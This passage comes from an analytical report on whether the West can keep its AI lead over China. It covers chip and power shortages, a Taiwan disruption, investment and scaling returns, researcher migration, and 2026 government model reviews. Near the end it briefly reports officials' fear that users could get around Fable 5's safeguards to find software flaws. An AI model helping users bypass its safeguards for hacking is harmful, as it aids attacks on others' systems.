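A federal moratorium, which Senator Bernie Sanders called for in December 2025, would leave developers nowhere else in the country to build. But if it stopped only new projects, sites already under construction would keep opening for a year or two. After that, American companies could still replace old chips with more efficient ones in existing buildings, or build in allied countries. The moratorium would slow them significantly only if it lasted well after the sites already under construction had opened.

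### Can China add power faster?

Electricity demand is growing much faster in China than in the United States. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts growth in 2026 of 5.5% in China and close to 2% in the United States. China also already uses more electricity, over 10,000 TWh a year compared with a little over 4,000 TWh in the United States. Chinese demand would therefore grow by about 570 TWh, more than all the world's data centres used in 2025, and American demand by about 80 TWh.

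The difference in new power plants is even larger. According to official figures from the two countries, China added about 540 GW of generating capacity in 2025 and the United States just over 50 GW. These figures exaggerate China's advantage, because most of the new Chinese plants are solar and wind farms that run well below full power on average. Even allowing for that, China could supply several times as much new electricity to data centres, if it had the chips to put in them.

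For now, a shortage of advanced chips, partly a result of export controls, keeps China from using its advantage in electricity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. An electricity shortage in the United States would therefore slow the leader without immediately speeding up China. Such a shortage would matter more towards the end of the decade, particularly if Chinese factories could make far more chips by then.

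### If Taiwan's factories stopped

An invasion, a blockade or a severe earthquake could stop chip production in Taiwan. This would affect Western companies almost at once, because TSMC does most of its manufacturing and advanced packaging there. In 2025, even wafers from its Arizona factory went to Taiwan for packaging.

American companies would keep the chips they already had, so they would begin the crisis with roughly seven times China's computing power. They would also keep their chip designers and, unless the crisis spread, access to ASML's machines and South Korean memory chips.

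Existing chips would remain useful for years. A generation of Nvidia chips falls below half of Nvidia's total computing power about four years after its introduction, according to Epoch AI. This happens because companies buy so many newer chips, so it would take longer if no newer chips arrived. Large cloud companies generally expect servers to last five or six years, and in a shortage they would have a strong reason to repair old ones.

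Replacing the lost factories would take longer than any shortage so far. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Expanding a working factory would be quicker, and the West has several outside Taiwan, including Samsung's in South Korea and Intel's in the United States.

Judging by Epoch AI's figures, these factories could help more than TSMC's 90% share implies. The world made about 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers in the period that supplied the AI chips of 2025. Companies other than TSMC made a tenth of them, or 320,000 to 350,000, while the four American designers used about 385,000 to 420,000. If the other companies' factories made only AI chips, they could in principle supply more than four-fifths of the wafers those designers used. In practice, the designers would first have to adapt their chips to another company's manufacturing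 process, which can take a year or more, and a smaller share of the chips might work. They would also need new packaging plants. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity fivefold in two years, but it already had the experience and the suppliers.

An annual supply at the 2025 level would also be far below what the West would have had without the crisis. The West would probably get very few new chips for the first two years, and supply would recover slowly over the next two. If South Korea were cut off as well, the recovery would take longer, because Micron would be the only large Western supplier of HBM left.

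China would keep its own chip factories, though these are less advanced and depend partly on foreign machines and materials. It would lose any chips it still received from TSMC, including those TSMC makes for Nvidia. Capturing Taiwan's factories intact would not solve the problem, because they need a steady supply of parts, chemicals and technical support from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States.

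The West would therefore lose more growth, and China would start with much less. Calculations based on *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in 2025, can make a Chinese developer draw level within about five years by freezing American computing power while Chinese production continues. But they start with a leading Chinese developer that has more than half the computing power of its American rival. Starting from the actual ratio for the two countries, 72 to 10 by Bogaart and colleagues' estimate, the time China would need to catch up depends mostly on how fast it could add chips:

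| Growth in China's total computing power | Years to match a frozen American total |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 2.2 |
| Doubling every year | 2.8 |
| 1.5-fold a year | 4.9 |
| Adding the same amount each year as its present total | 6.2 |

If a tenth of American chips also failed each year, doubling would be enough for China to catch up in about 2.5 years. The first two rows are optimistic for China, because they assume very rapid growth in domestic production during a crisis that could also disrupt its imports and economy. Assuming that American computing power would stay frozen for five years is too pessimistic for the West, since factories outside Taiwan would probably be supplying new chips well before then. China would have its best chance of having more computing power between the second and fourth years, if its factories grew quickly and the Western replacements were late. It would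 still need to use those chips to train better models.

### What each shortage could cost

A year's delay in adding chips does not cost a full year of progress, because algorithms continue to improve. Suppose that a leading developer's compute normally grows by a factor of c each year and that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of a. If a shortage cuts the growth in compute to c′, then

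months lost per year = 12 × (ln c − ln c′) / (ln c + ln a)

where ln is the natural logarithm, which turns growth factors into rates that can be added. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives c as about 5 and a as 2 to 6. If compute stopped growing completely, c′ would be 1, and a developer would lose between 5.7 and 8.4 months for every year without growth. The same formula gives the costs of milder shortages:

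| Shortage | Yearly growth in a leading developer's compute | Months lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, packaging or advanced wafers | 2.5-fold, the same as chip sales | 2 to 4 |
| Electricity | 3.6-fold, if growth in overall supply slows from 2.5-fold to 1.8-fold | 1 to 2 |
| Federal moratorium, after current sites open | 1.4-fold, from replacing old chips | 4 to 7 |
| Loss of Taiwan | None | 6 to 8 |

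These figures could be too low, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms and a long shortage would slow that work too. They could also be too high for the first year, when developers could shift chips from other uses to their most important training runs. The delays from chip and electricity shortages would also overlap, because a data centre needs both. A company that is already waiting for memory loses little more time if its grid connection is late as well.

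If the memory shortage ends after 2027, it would set the leading American developers back about two to four months, counting from now. Limited electricity would delay them by perhaps four to seven months in total by the end of 2030, but that delay would be spread over four years in which they could also make gains. If the loss of Taiwan left them with almost no new chips for two to four years, they would lose 11 to 34 months. China would lose time in that crisis too, so its developers would gain less than that on the Americans.

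## What if money runs out or scaling brings smaller gains?

Even with enough chips and electricity, developers can keep expanding only if someone pays for it and larger models keep getting better. In 2026 models improved faster than most forecasters had expected, and investors kept paying. But the large cloud companies now spend most of the cash they generate on data centres, and they are borrowing more. A fall in investment is therefore the more immediate risk for Western developers, who could lose about four to seven months of progress for every year it lasted. Weaker returns from scaling would slow Chinese developers too, once they reached the same level.

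### Nesov's argument

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the growth in training compute seen this decade might take until about 2050 to repeat. It starts from the systems that train frontier models:

| Year | Training system | Computing power (2022 = 1) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips | 1 | |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 14 | $4–5 billion |
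| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 160 | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | Projected | 2,000 | $140 billion |
| 2030 | Projected | More than 20,000 | $770 billion |

Computing power grew about 3.55-fold a year between 2022 and 2026, partly because budgets grew and partly because chips improved. Between the 2024 and 2026 systems, cost rose 2.35-fold a year and computing power per dollar rose about 1.4-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives annual growth of 3.3-fold, close to the four-year average.

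Budgets therefore contribute most of the growth, and they cannot rise at this rate for long. Nesov considers a $140 billion system in 2028 just about plausible, but not a $770 billion one in 2030 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. If budgets stopped growing, computing power would grow only 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would then take

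ln 2,000 / ln 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years

which leads to 2050. Changing the assumptions moves the date by only a few years. If budgets kept growing by 10% a year, the repeat would end in the mid-2040s. A one-off 60% fall in prices, about the most that chipmakers could offer by giving up their profits, would save less than three years.

Text would run short at about the same time. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so if the best ratio of tokens to parameters is r,

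tokens needed = √(r × compute / 6)

In 2022, researchers found that r was about 20. Nesov estimates that it could be 240 for newer "sparse" models, which use only a small fraction of their parameters on each token (the formula counts only those). A sparse model that made full use of the 2026 system would need 400 trillion tokens, and one trained on the 2028 system would need 1,400 trillion. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion tokens before filtering. Developers can repeat the same text about five times with little loss, but reaching 1,400 trillion tokens with 100 trillion tokens of text would mean repeating it 14 times.

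Reinforcement learning needs much less text, but Nesov suspects that it mostly draws out abilities the base model (the model before this training) already has. The evidence is an experiment that measured how often models solve a problem at least once in a given number of attempts. With few attempts, models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models, but the base models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts.

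For example, suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. It solves about one problem if it gets one attempt at each, and about 98 if it gets 400. Reinforcement learning then produces a model that always solves 80 of the problems and never solves the other 20. The trained model is far more useful, but it can solve fewer problems. In the experiment, with further training, the base model overtook the trained one after even fewer attempts, so Nesov infers that the base model's abilities might set a ceiling.

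Nesov concludes that progress could take decades if reinforcement learning fails to create new general abilities and models from around 2030 fall short of the most important thresholds.

### Can the spending continue?

Revenue has grown faster than forecasters expected. Todd puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion a year by July 2026 (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (The Straits Times, *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*, 2026). That is more than the $16.3 billion reported for the first half of the year (Rijo, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, 2026).

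Anthropic is also close to covering its running costs, with an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Its net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that came from non-cash accounting charges linked to the company's rising valuation.

Even this growth might not pay for Nesov's 2030 system. If the two companies' revenue doubled every year from July 2026, it would reach $1.6 trillion a year by July 2030, and a $770 billion system would cost about half a year's revenue. That is conceivable, but Anthropic's growth had already slowed by the third quarter, partly because of competition from cheaper models, many of them Chinese.

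The largest cloud companies pay for much of the construction. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made more than $210 billion in capital investments in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to invest $720–740 billion in 2026, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. The $140 billion training system for 2028 would take about a seventh of the 2027 total, so it looks affordable.

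But $1 trillion would be an increase of only 35 to 39%. With computing power per dollar rising 1.4-fold, these companies' computing purchases would grow about 1.9-fold in 2027, compared with 2.6-fold at the third quarter's rate of spending growth. A single developer's spending can grow faster than the total for a while, but total AI spending is already growing more slowly than Nesov's projection for the largest systems.

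The cash to pay for it is running down. The four companies' combined free cash flow (the money left after running costs and capital investment) was $62 billion over the past year, down 70% from the year before. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Phillips (2026) reports in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that Meta's shares fell 7% after its results, although the company still had more than $82 billion in cash and securities.

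Borrowing fills some of the gap. One estimate of AI-related debt issuance in 2026 has reached $599 billion, and a Federal Reserve measure exceeds $680 billion, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). The Bank of England expects the large cloud companies to issue over $305 billion of bonds this year, about 8% of all investment-grade bonds issued worldwide. Including leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, the Bank puts their potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Eren's *Building AI on credit* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, finds that long-term debt and off-balance-sheet deals finance a rising share of AI investment. In Baird-Remba's *AI bond deluge tests credit market's appetite* (2026), credit strategists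 said the volume of new bonds was straining investors' portfolios.

The companies also depend on one another. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing power, and it owes at least $269 billion of that to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If Anthropic's growth disappointed investors, these cloud companies would have less income and less reason to add computing capacity.

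Investors were still interested in late November. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Several media outlets had expected about $100 billion, but Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, notes that the shares rose on a day when American stock indexes hit seven-month lows.

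### Are the returns getting smaller?

Results in 2026 give little sign of it. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that most were too low:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
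| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

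Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had guessed that progress might slow towards its pre-2024 pace, but it did not. Low test scores also misled Todd, because scores rise slowly at first even when capability grows steadily.

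Models also improved outside mathematics and programming. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its puzzle environments, but frontier models scored under 1%. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70% on that setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

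These results count against the idea that reinforcement learning can achieve only limited gains. In 2025, Nesov had seen no public evidence that such training worked far beyond competition mathematics and programming. The results are weaker evidence against the rest of the argument, because Nesov expected compute to grow fast until about 2028, which is consistent with rapid progress in 2026.

Data could still run short on schedule. Meta used 40 trillion tokens for a model in 2025. If datasets kept growing from there at the recent rate of 2.5-fold a year, they would exhaust Common Crawl in about two years, and five repetitions of it by early 2029. Developers can add video, add text written by other models, or find methods that learn more from each page. People become experts after reading a tiny fraction of the text used to train a model, which means that much better methods must be possible,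 but nobody knows when developers will find them.

### Work that software cannot check

The success in mathematics may not carry over to all intellectual work. A computer can check a proof, so a model that succeeds only once in a thousand attempts has still solved the problem. The same success rate is nearly useless for business strategies or research plans, because someone would have to judge all thousand attempts. The limit Nesov describes would therefore do the least harm in mathematics. Reinforcement learning also works best there, because software can reward the right answers.

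Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended research and write papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. These are early tests, and the researchers expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But most of the forecasts Todd scored were about checkable tasks. Forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

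If the gap persists, AI could become superhuman at mathematics and programming and still fall short of advanced AI as defined here. But the gap might not persist, because much of AI research can also be checked, for example by testing whether a new training method produces a better model. Models that are good at this work could help researchers find ways to train on tasks that are harder to check.

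The cost of reasoning could also slow progress. A developer trains a model once and spreads the cost over all its users, but it pays for reasoning every time someone asks a question. If better answers took 100 times as much computing power, a $20 monthly subscription would have to cost up to $2,000. Companies may pay such prices for work that would otherwise take an engineer a week, but most consumers won't. But costs are falling quickly. Fitzgerald quotes Meta as expecting its Muse models to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

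### If investment fell

American developers could keep going if investors pulled back. Anthropic's share sale raised more than the $70 billion the company has to pay before September 2027. The four cloud companies had positive free cash flow over the past year, so without new loans they could keep investing at roughly last year's level, but not at the third quarter's rate. Google would be the safest of the three leading developers, because its advertising business makes money whether or not its AI does.

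The formula from the discussion of chip shortages gives a rough estimate of the time lost. It compares the slump with the recent fivefold yearly growth in training compute. The estimate assumes that sales of computing power were growing 2.5-fold a year before the slump, that each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power as it did the year before, and that a leading developer's compute then grows at the same rate as the total.

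| Spending on new chips | Growth in total computing power in the first year | Months lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Stops growing | 1.8-fold | 4 to 5 |
| Falls by half, then stays level | 1.4-fold | 4 to 7 |

Halving spending delays progress only a little, because old chips stay in use and new ones keep getting better. The strongest developers might be delayed even less, since they could buy computing power cheaply from companies that had built too much, but weaker developers might go bankrupt.

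A fall in investment would probably hurt AI developers in China less than those in the West, and it could slow the West alone. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on outside investors to meet commitments far larger than their revenue. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can pay for AI from their other businesses, and the Chinese government could support smaller developers. Chinese companies are already short of advanced chips, so they would lose less computing power if funding fell. But most Chinese developers are private companies too, and a worldwide market crash would hurt them. The American government could also step in to support its own industry.

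### If returns weakened

Smaller gains from scaling would slow all developers. By scaling01's trend lines, the best Chinese models are about 15 points behind Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Suppose everyone's progress beyond Fable 5.2's level fell from 14 points a year to seven. Chinese developers would reach that level in about a year, when the Americans would be seven points above it. Both would then gain seven points a year, so the gap would stay at seven points.

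The capability gap would halve, but the remaining seven points would still be a year's progress. Chinese developers would catch up only if American developers stopped completely or if the Chinese found a better way past the obstacle. Their chances would improve, because American developers' much larger chip supply would help less if extra compute brought smaller gains. New ideas would matter more, though researchers would still need chips to test them.

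Smaller gains from scaling could also reduce investment. Investors are paying for models that do not exist yet, and a few disappointing models could make investors doubt the whole plan. American developers would then lose funding just as Chinese developers were catching up.

### Telling the two apart

| Evidence | Fall in investment | Weaker returns |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | Falls first | Continues at first |
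| Chip orders and rental prices | Fall early | Hold up until investors lose confidence |
| Gain from each tenfold increase in training compute | Unchanged | Shrinks at several companies |
| Chinese models | Keep improving past the level where American ones slow down | Slow down at about the same level |

The most direct test of whether scaling is bringing smaller gains is how much models improve with each increase in compute, but outsiders rarely know how much compute a developer used. They can also mistake a release delay for weaker returns. FrontierMath scores are now too close to the maximum to show much more progress, so new and open-ended tests are better evidence of whether models are still improving.

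Financial trouble would become visible well before its effect on models did. A commenter on Nesov's post guesses that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers would still be learning to use the chips they had. So if investment fell in 2027, that year's models might still look as impressive as ever.

The signs so far point to financial strain rather than smaller gains from scaling. Free cash flow has fallen sharply and debt is rising, while the two strongest American models, released in November, improved capability by more than the trend implied. The next important evidence will be the four cloud companies' spending plans for 2027. If they cut those plans while new models kept improving, financial strain would have started the slowdown.

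## Could the West lose the researchers it depends on?

American developers rely heavily on researchers from abroad, above all from China, but few of those researchers have left so far. The bigger change is that more Chinese graduates now stay in China from the start. If an American developer suddenly lost all its Chinese-educated researchers, it might lose two weeks to three months of progress per year.

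### Where leading researchers come from

Nobody has a list of the people who can build a frontier model, so most counts use authors at NeurIPS, a selective annual AI conference. The newest count is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, September 2026), which traces more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference from first degree to current employer. According to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026), the researchers entered these career histories themselves on the conference's submission platform.

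MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, made similar counts for 2019 and 2022 from smaller samples. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives MacroPolo's 2019 figures, which cover 675 authors.

| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
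| Share of those Chinese graduates who work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

Only 13% of the 2025 authors took their first degree in the United States, and 89% of those work there. American graduates therefore make up about a third of the authors who work in the country. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* reports that American and Chinese graduates together made up 75% of top researchers at American institutions in 2022. If that still holds, about 40% of the authors working in the United States are Chinese graduates, more than the American share.

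The leading companies also rely on Chinese graduates, though estimates vary widely. The Economist found that 15% of contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university. According to a leaked list, half of the original members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. Both figures appear in *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

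The conference counts may exaggerate the American decline. NeurIPS accepts far more papers than it used to, so a smaller American share can still mean more people. The counts also include only researchers who publish. Google was the leading employer of these authors in 2022 and Peking University was in 2025, but a company that keeps its methods secret falls in the ranking even if nobody leaves. Broader counts favour China more. Digital Science, a research data company, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, but most of the researchers it counts have probably never worked on a frontier model.

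### Few leave, but fewer arrive

For 2025, Ma and Yang report a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures compare where researchers work now with where they took their first degrees, perhaps decades ago, so they don't measure movement in a single year. The same is true of the widely quoted ratio of Chinese graduates working in the United States to American graduates working in China, which is 30 to 1, down from 46 to 1 in 2022.

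Sheehan and Zhuang followed up on the 100 Chinese graduates at American institutions in MacroPolo's 2019 sample. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. On average, less than 2% of the group left for China each year.

*China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026), however, reports a Stanford finding that the flow of AI experts into the United States is slowing to a trickle. Both findings can be true because people who settled in America years ago can stay while younger ones choose not to come. Sheehan and Zhuang's sample also includes nobody who arrived after 2019, and recent graduates may be more willing to go home. One doctoral student at the University of Texas told KrASIA, in *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, that about 30% of the AI researchers around them return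 to China.

### Visas, grants and suspicion

In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners. A federal judge struck down the fee in June 2026, and the Department of Homeland Security then proposed a $103,265 fee through the normal rulemaking process (Bureaucracy Times, *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee*, 2026). In July, an appeals court refused to suspend the judge's order (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026). Trump renewed the original fee in September, although the courts were still blocking it (Anderson, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, 2026).

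The leading developers could easily pay the fee. A thousand foreign hires would cost about $100 million in fees, or 0.2% of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. The fee would be a much bigger problem for a start-up with ten employees, and some of the next important ideas may come from start-ups.

Student visas probably matter more. Around 90% of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a doctorate have historically stayed long term, so turning away a doctoral student usually means losing a long-term researcher. A presidential order from 2020 still bars some Chinese graduate students, and Ma has called for its repeal.

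Cuts to research funding would also reduce the number of doctoral students, because grants pay for many of their places. The White House proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's 2026 budget by more than half, although Congress rejected most of the cut. A doctorate takes five or six years, so a loss of places in 2026 would not reduce the number of graduates companies could hire until about 2031.

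Security screening could cause a faster loss. From 2018, American prosecutors brought cases against Chinese researchers, and many of the cases collapsed. In a 2021 survey, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Most have stayed despite such treatment. But if the government barred Chinese citizens from frontier laboratories, companies could lose many experienced people within weeks. The loss would be smaller than the shares above suggest, since many people with Chinese degrees are now American citizens.

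### China recruits, and restricts travel

Chinese companies can now offer work close to the frontier, which few could do ten years ago. KrASIA reports that Yao Shunyu, a prominent OpenAI researcher, left to become Tencent's chief AI scientist. Chinese AI and chip companies are also giving engineers shares to keep them. But China is struggling to attract researchers without ties to the country, despite a new visa for scientists and generous grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

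The Chinese government has also made it harder for AI specialists to leave the country. Since early 2026 it has restricted foreign travel by leading specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026) cites a September Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need permission too, even for short trips. Officials had become more worried about losing talent after Meta bought the Chinese-founded start-up Manus for $2 billion, a deal Beijing later forced it to undo. New rules in September also let the authorities impose exit bans on people they consider a danger to industrial or technological security, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

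These limits keep some researchers out of reach of American recruiters, but they could also backfire. A Chinese researcher in California who is thinking of joining DeepSeek now has to consider that it may be hard to leave China again, and ambitious students in China have a reason to go abroad before they become important enough to need permission to leave.

### The people behind DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the best-studied example of what Chinese graduates can do at home. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a study for Stanford's Hoover Institution, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, to reconstruct where 223 authors across five DeepSeek papers had studied and worked. The Hoover Institution repeated the analysis in June 2026 with two more papers.

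| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| At an American institution at some point | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

In the first study, 31 of the 49 authors with American experience had spent only a year in the United States. Nine had stayed for five years or more, and only three of those nine were still at American institutions. Zegart and Johnston conclude that the United States trains researchers who then take their skills to China.

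This is consistent with the finding that 87 of 100 stayed, because the two studies start from different groups. Sheehan and Zhuang began with people in America and checked where they went. Zegart and Johnston began with people who had worked for a Chinese company, so most of those who had been to America had come back. Their data show that DeepSeek benefits from American training, but not what share of American-trained researchers return.

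Some of the career histories also look wrong. The listed American institutions include Boston Children's Hospital, the drug company Pfizer and a maker of fuel cells. OpenAlex has probably confused some DeepSeek authors with other people of the same name. Without those errors, the share who had never left China would probably be higher.

Zegart and Johnston also dispute the idea that DeepSeek's staff were inexperienced. The 31 people who worked on all five papers had a median of 501 citations, compared with 338 for the 265 authors OpenAI listed for o1. But this compares DeepSeek's core group with OpenAI's whole team, and the median for DeepSeek's full list was 249. The safer conclusion is that China can staff a competitive laboratory mostly with people it trained itself, so American visa policy could not stop Chinese developers from catching up.

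### How much would a loss matter?

A small group of researchers does much of the most important work. DeepSeek credited 194 people on the paper for R1, its first well-known reasoning model, but named only 18 as core contributors. Losing a few core contributors could hurt a company more than losing a hundred other employees.

One departure can also create a rival. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten people in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who moved to China, founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Three years later, its Kimi K3 model was about five months behind the best American models. But hiring a star does not guarantee quick results. The Chinese models that were closest to the American frontier in 2026 came from Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, not from Tencent, which had hired Yao.

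Researchers who leave take practical knowledge that never appears in papers, such as which experiments failed and how to rescue a failing training run. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), an analyst named Li calls this the "tacit layer" and warns that it stops spreading when researchers stop moving. This knowledge is most valuable in the first months after a researcher leaves, because the former employer keeps learning. A recruit can help a follower catch up with what the leader knew when the recruit left, but the follower needs its own discoveries to go further.

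Those discoveries require chips. The United States has about seven times China's computing power and fewer NeurIPS authors, so it has almost nine times as much computing power per author. The gap between individual companies may be smaller, but a researcher who moves to China will usually have fewer chips for experiments. China's larger research workforce has not produced better models than the United States has, which is evidence against the argument in Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech and what the US is overlooking* that talent, not chips, is the core of the competition.

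The formula used for chip shortages also gives a rough price for losing researchers. With compute growing fivefold a year and algorithms improving by a factor of *a*, algorithms account for this share of progress:

s = ln a / (ln 5 + ln a)

If *a* is between 2 and 6, *s* is between 30% and 53%. If a developer loses a fraction *x* of its researchers and cannot replace them, and its algorithmic improvement slows by the same fraction, it loses 12 × *s* × *x* months of progress per year.

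| Loss | Share of researchers | Months lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a Chinese degree, using the GPT-5 figure | 15% | 0.5 to 1 |
| Everyone from China, using the figure for Meta's laboratory | 50% | 2 to 3 |

If researchers left at the rate seen in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, the West would lose a few days of progress in the first year. The estimates could be too low if the best people left first, or too high because those who stayed would have more chips each. They also leave out what China would gain. If the departing researchers joined Chinese developers, the gap would narrow faster, because Chinese progress would speed up while Western progress slowed.

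### When AI does more of the research

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading laboratories, so a company needs fewer people to test a given number of ideas. Suppose programming used to take 60% of a research team's time and AI now does all of it. Forty people can then do what used to take a hundred. The company would probably keep all hundred and try more ideas until it ran out of chips for experiments. It could then lose some staff without slowing down much.

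The people who choose the experiments are harder to replace, because AI agents still do poorly at open-ended research. If each senior researcher now directs many AI agents, a bad choice wastes more computing power than before. Losing someone with excellent judgement may therefore do more damage than it used to, even though losing an average programmer does less.

Chinese developers can use AI for research as well, but with weaker models and fewer chips to run them on. If AI systems learned to choose good experiments too, the size of a country's research workforce would depend mainly on its chips, and China's advantage in graduates would matter much less.

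## Would government rules or voluntary delays cost the West its lead?

The government rules and voluntary delays of 2026 kept American models from the public for between 12 days and about two months. They hardly affected training, so they barely reduced the West's lead of roughly a year. A ban on training, or on using new models for research, would reduce the lead far more if it lasted many months and applied only in the West. The US government came closest to such a ban in June, when it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's two best models for almost three weeks.

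### What Washington did in 2026

President Trump's administration opposed AI regulation at the start of 2026. In December 2025 Trump had signed an order to pre-empt or penalise burdensome state laws, according to the law firm DWT (2025). Officials became more cautious in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. In May the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI already had similar agreements.

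On 2 June Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told officials to design a voluntary review of "covered frontier models" but gave them no authority to require a licence for new models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. A developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners". Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). PBS reported that Trump had cancelled a signing event in May, telling reporters that nothing should "get in the way of that lead" over China.

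Ten days later the Commerce Department used export-control law against Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. American law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer.

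Officials feared that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method it had seen found only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Two weeks later the government let Mythos 5 return to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026), and on 30 June it withdrew the controls. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Anthropic promised to let officials test future models before release. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days after the directive.

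OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June. At the government's request, it gave the model to only about 20 approved partners (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government was "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer CAISI's questions. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reported the government's approval on 8 July, 12 days after the planned launch.

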